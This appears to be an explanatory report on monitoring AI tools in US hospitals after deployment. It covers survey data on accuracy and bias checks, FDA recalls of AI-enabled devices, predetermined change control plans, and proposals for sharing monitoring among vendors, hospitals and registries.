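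ASTP, the federal health technology office, has since published figures from the 2024 survey:

| Hospitals using predictive AI that checked | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least some models after installation | Not asked | 79% |
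| All or most models after installation | Not asked | 58% |

The figures from Nong and colleagues are close to the 2023 figures for all or most models, so comparing their 61% with the 82% for 2024 would greatly exaggerate the progress. Hospitals started checking more of their models, but the share that checked any hardly changed.

These are hospitals' own reports, and only about half of those surveyed replied. The published figures also don't show how thorough the checks were, so a hospital that looked at each model once could count the same as one that reviews them every week. In 2024, 18% of hospitals using predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked about checks after installation. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, so that answer probably means the hospital has no organized monitoring.

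Three-quarters of hospitals said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four such people or groups. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one would, but each may assume that another is checking the model.

In an interview with the podcast Tradeoffs (2025), Nong described an earlier study of 13 academic medical centers. Some had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others a single person decided which tools to use. She worries more about models used for billing and scheduling than about clinical models, which quality and legal staff already watch. She also says hospitals with few resources must either use tools they can't check or go without AI that might help their patients.

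### Recalls

Recalls are the most visible sign of trouble after a device goes on sale. A recall doesn't always take the device out of use, because the company can often fix the fault with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-authorized AI devices to the agency's recall records in November 2024.

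Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, with 182 recall events among them. Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. About 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the 182 events.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. The analysis adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Among devices recalled at least once, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for those with a retrospective or prospective test.

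The finding supports asking for better tests before sale, but it doesn't prove that better tests would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public FDA summaries, so some companies may have done tests that the summaries don't mention. They also didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and a fault is more likely to be found in a product with thousands of users. Wider use may help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest investor pressure to launch quickly as another possible reason.

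The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, and it didn't offer any others.

Recalls are a poor measure of gradual decline. Some recalls concern physical hazards that may have nothing to do with the AI, while a model that slowly becomes less accurate may never be recalled because nobody notices. The FDA's form for reporting problems is also poorly suited to reporting such decline. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for a shift between the training data and current patients.

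### Updates agreed in advance

A company usually needs to submit a new FDA application to make a significant change to a cleared device. In *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, Yuba and Iwasaki (2023) found eight AI imaging products whose makers had applied again after a change, on average 348 days after the previous approval. For six of the eight, the changes included support for another brand or type of imaging equipment.

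A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for such changes in advance. Under FDA guidance from August 2025, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the company follows the plan, it doesn't have to submit a new application for those changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan isn't blanket permission for the software to learn on its own, serve a new purpose or use an entirely different model.

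Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already had this kind of update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could be in both the training and test data, and the company had to show that the new version's results for patient subgroups were not meaningfully worse than the old version's.

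About 10% of clearances in 2025 included a plan, according to Stanford HAI, but that figure doesn't measure how many devices have been updated under one. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a company describes in its first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

These plans could get repairs to hospitals months sooner. They also let a hospital's software change without a new FDA review to alert anyone. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance required and how the company will inform users, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. A hospital still has to test each new version on its own patients, because a version that meets the company's targets may do worse on that hospital's scanners.

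### New guidance and the FDA's work with ECRI

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. They recommend that hospitals monitor their tools according to risk and report safety problems confidentially, so that others can learn from them. The guidance also covers governance, privacy, data security, bias and staff training. A hospital can use it to decide what its policy should include, but the guidance doesn't provide staff or set alarm limits.

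That same month, the FDA asked for comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Its questions covered performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, what should trigger a closer look, how users affect results, and what had helped or hindered monitoring. The agency was most interested in methods already in wide clinical use. It stated that the request isn't guidance and doesn't propose any policy change.

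On November 18, 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part. It has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. The two projects complement each other because regular measurement can reveal a slow decline in performance that staff might not notice and report. Health Data Management reports that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals, so it is too early to judge how much the work will achieve.

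### Maker, hospital or third party

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may carry lower risk and may not need monitoring after sale. Locking a model prevents it from learning something harmful while in use, but it can still perform worse with new scanners, codes or patients, and it can't adapt to them.

Existing rules require makers to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Complaints are a good way to detect software that crashes, but they are much less likely to reveal a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, because no single doctor sees enough cases to notice. RAPS also reports that inspectors often find problems with how device makers in general handle complaints and feedback.

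The American Hospital Association wants vendors to be responsible for checking their models after installation, under standards that specify performance measures, thresholds for further checks, and a duty to inform users. Vendors know how their models work, can compare many hospitals, and can fix faults for all of them at once. But they often don't know patients' outcomes, and bad results could cost them sales. Hospitals have the outcomes and can see whether staff respond to alerts, although many have too few cases or staff to monitor a model alone.

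The association also wants exempt decision support excluded from any monitoring standards, partly because hospitals may build such tools to use for only a few months. That is reasonable for a short project, but some risk models stay in use for years. The FDA has little power over software that isn't legally a device, so hospitals would have to monitor these models themselves or require monitoring in their contracts.

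A third party could combine results from many hospitals. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes registries that pool results from health systems, along with regular retesting on existing test data. Retesting on the same data can show whether an update has changed the model's answers, but it can't show whether patients have changed. The registries could show this if hospitals contribute outcomes as well as scores. *Washington Download* (2025), from AMIA, an association of health informatics specialists, also supports sharing data between institutions.

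Ten hospitals with 20 sepsis cases a year each could pool their cases and detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% in about seven months, while one hospital alone would need five and a half years. But pooling can hide a local fault. If a broken laboratory connection halves sensitivity at one of the ten hospitals, the combined figure falls only from 80% to 76%.

Hospitals, an independent registry and the model's maker should therefore probably divide the work. Each hospital should monitor its own inputs, alerts and staff responses, since this takes only days and doesn't require many cases. The registry should measure accuracy across hospitals, and the maker should have to investigate any decline and tell every customer what it finds. Small hospitals may need grants or technical help to contribute their data, as the American Hospital Association suggests. Otherwise the registry would mostly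 cover large, well-equipped hospitals, and a model could get worse for rural patients without anyone noticing.
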